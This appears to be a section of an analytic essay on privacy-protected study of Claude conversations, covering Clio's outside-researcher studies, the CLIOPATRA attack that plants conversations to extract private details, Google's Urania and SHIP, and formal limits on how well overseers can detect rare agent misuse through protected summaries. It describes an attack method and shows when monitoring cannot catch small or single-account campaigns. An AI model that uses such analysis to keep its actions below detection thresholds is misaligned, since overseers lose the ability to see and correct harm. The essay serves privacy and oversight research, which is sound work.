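In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study Claude conversations through its system: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic's staff read all the descriptions before sharing them, and edited or removed 2–3%. Anthropic published the results in August.

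Anthropic gave the clusters to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify someone. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained distinctive phrases from the tool. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation, since the link revealed nothing about an identifiable person or organisation. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

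Annamalai and colleagues replied in an October revision of their paper that the audit had assumed too weak an adversary. The auditors received finished clusters, so they could test what a reader might learn from the clusters, but they couldn't plant conversations. The audit's result therefore doesn't contradict CLIOPATRA.

Anthropic had considered planting conversations and judged it possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a study's sample only after the study, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant them or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a tight enough cluster and pass automated and human review. Anthropic separately considered malicious researchers, who know the question but never run the software themselves or see a conversation.

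Annamalai and colleagues worry about someone who combines the two roles, such as a researcher or a researcher's acquaintance who knows the design of a study and plants conversations for it. This is a fair objection to Anthropic's argument about secrecy. The designers of a study that compares usage before and after a model release, as METR's did, would also have a good idea of the dates. Human review may not help much either. When Annamalai and colleagues changed the attack so that its summaries would look harmless, it still gave an answer for 25% of targets with the Claude models, compared with 26% before.

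Random sampling is harder to overcome. Suppose people have 250 million conversations with Claude during the study period, and the software samples 250,000 of them, or one in a thousand. To get about 50 planted conversations into the sample, an attacker would need to plant about 50,000. Annamalai and colleagues point out that malicious actors reportedly operate on this scale already. But the target's own conversation would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled, however many conversations the attacker planted. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, as it did in the largest test, its overall chance of success would be one in 50,000.

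Anthropic is therefore probably right that its published studies pose little risk to any particular person, although the audit didn't test this. An action memory wouldn't have the same protection, because it has to cover every action and a company watching its own agents may have far fewer records than Anthropic. An employee who can give an agent tasks and read the weekly summaries would be in much the same position as the adversary in CLIOPATRA.

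### Urania: a guarantee and its cost

Clio's protection depends on models following their instructions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a system from Google that doesn't rely on this. It provides differential privacy, the formal limit described earlier on how much one record can change the output:

1. The software adds noise while it computes the cluster centres.
2. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that fall below a minimum.
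3. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200.
4. The software adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords in each cluster.
5. Another model writes the summary from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

If a model misbehaves in step 3, it can still pick only five words from the list for any one conversation. The total privacy loss ε is the sum of the losses from the separate steps. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public set of conversations and counted how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries:

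| Total ε | Largest factor by which one conversation can change a probability | Topics kept | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 24 million | 72% | about 3,700 |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 46% | about 3,300 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 27% | not stated |
| 5 | 148 | 8% | about 300 |

The guarantee in the first row is so loose that it ensures almost no protection in the worst case. It becomes somewhat meaningful only in the last row, where most of the topics have disappeared. Liu and colleagues attribute much of this loss to the clustering step, which produces fewer useful centres as the noise increases, so a better clustering algorithm might keep more topics.

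The remaining summaries are also vague. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", perhaps because "Russian" wasn't on the keyword list. When a language model compared the summaries, it chose Urania's 62–70% of the time. But when it scored them separately, both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so this is only weak evidence that Urania's summaries are useful.

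Urania did make CLIOPATRA less reliable. At ε = 25, a looser privacy setting than any in the table, the share of the attack's answers that were correct fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the models. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a summary, so the adversary could no longer trust the summaries. At ε = 50, the attack was again correct every time with the Qwen models. Kairouz co-wrote both papers, so this wasn't an independent test of Urania.

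The loss of detail may be acceptable for studying broad trends. Google used Urania on real conversations in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a study of what people ask its image generator to make. Detailed questions are harder to answer from protected summaries. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could answer questions about the WildChat conversations without seeing them. The model answered 6–7% correctly using only Urania's summaries, and 53–63% using SHIP, which instead releases an artificial table with similar statistics. SHIP was designed for this kind of question, so the comparison favours it.

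SHIP also tries to recover rare categories that the noise hides. A model suggests categories that are probably missing, using general knowledge rather than the private records. An overseer could use this to look for known types of misuse, but it wouldn't help find a type that nobody had thought of.

SHIP also missed the longer sequences when Chen and colleagues used it to find the order of topics in each conversation. A particular sequence of several topics is rare even if each topic is common. The same would be true of a long series of agent actions that are dangerous only in combination.

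### Why protection hides what an overseer is looking for

Differential privacy must hide rare events to some extent, because it limits what anyone can learn from a small number of records. Suppose a detector reads only the protected summaries and raises a false alarm with probability *q* when there is no attack. If an attack then adds *m* records, the detector's chance *p* of raising an alarm can be at most

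*p* ≤ e^(*m*ε) *q*.

This leaves out the small extra allowance that systems such as Urania make. For ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the limits are:

| Attack records | Highest possible chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 10 or more | no limit |

A better detector cannot raise these limits. A single deletion of a customer folder is nearly impossible to detect, while a campaign of ten or more deletions might be detectable. A larger ε would raise the limit on detecting one record, but it would weaken the protection of an innocent user's record by the same amount.

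Protection also depends on whether the guarantee covers records or people. Urania protects one conversation at a time, so someone with a hundred conversations on the same subject gets much weaker protection. Liu and colleagues leave protecting whole users to future work. That guarantee would treat all the records from one account as a single contribution, which would make an attacker with one account almost impossible to detect, however many actions the agent took.

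Minimum cluster sizes have a similar effect without the formal guarantee. If a cluster needs at least 50 accounts, the forty deletions from forty accounts won't appear as a separate cluster. Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so the deletions might end up in a larger group of routine file work. Raising the minimum, as Anthropic plans to do, would hide larger campaigns too. But a minimum doesn't always hide a small group. If a table covers 99 of 100 conversations and omits only one category, a reader can work out that the last conversation belongs to that category.

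Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size for safety work, which makes smaller groups visible, but users' privacy then depends on the few people who can open the results. Outside researchers receive only the protected version, so they can study common behaviour but can't check whether Anthropic is missing rare misuse.
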